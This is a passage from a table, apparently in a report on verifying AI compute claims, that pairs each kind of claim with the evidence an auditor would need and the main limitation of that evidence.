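| "The company performed *X* in total" | The evidence for both a minimum and a maximum at every site | Gives a range, not an exact figure |
| "Model A used *X* at this site" | Request and job records, the model's architecture and re-execution, with the site's meter as an upper limit | Work booked to another model |
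| "Customer B used *X*" | For rented servers: billing records and a separate meter. For purchased tokens: request records, the model's architecture and re-execution | Rental records give only an upper limit |
| "An average coding task takes *X*" | A definition of the task, every call from tasks that the auditor picks at random, the model's architecture and re-execution | Missing calls by subagents or failed attempts |
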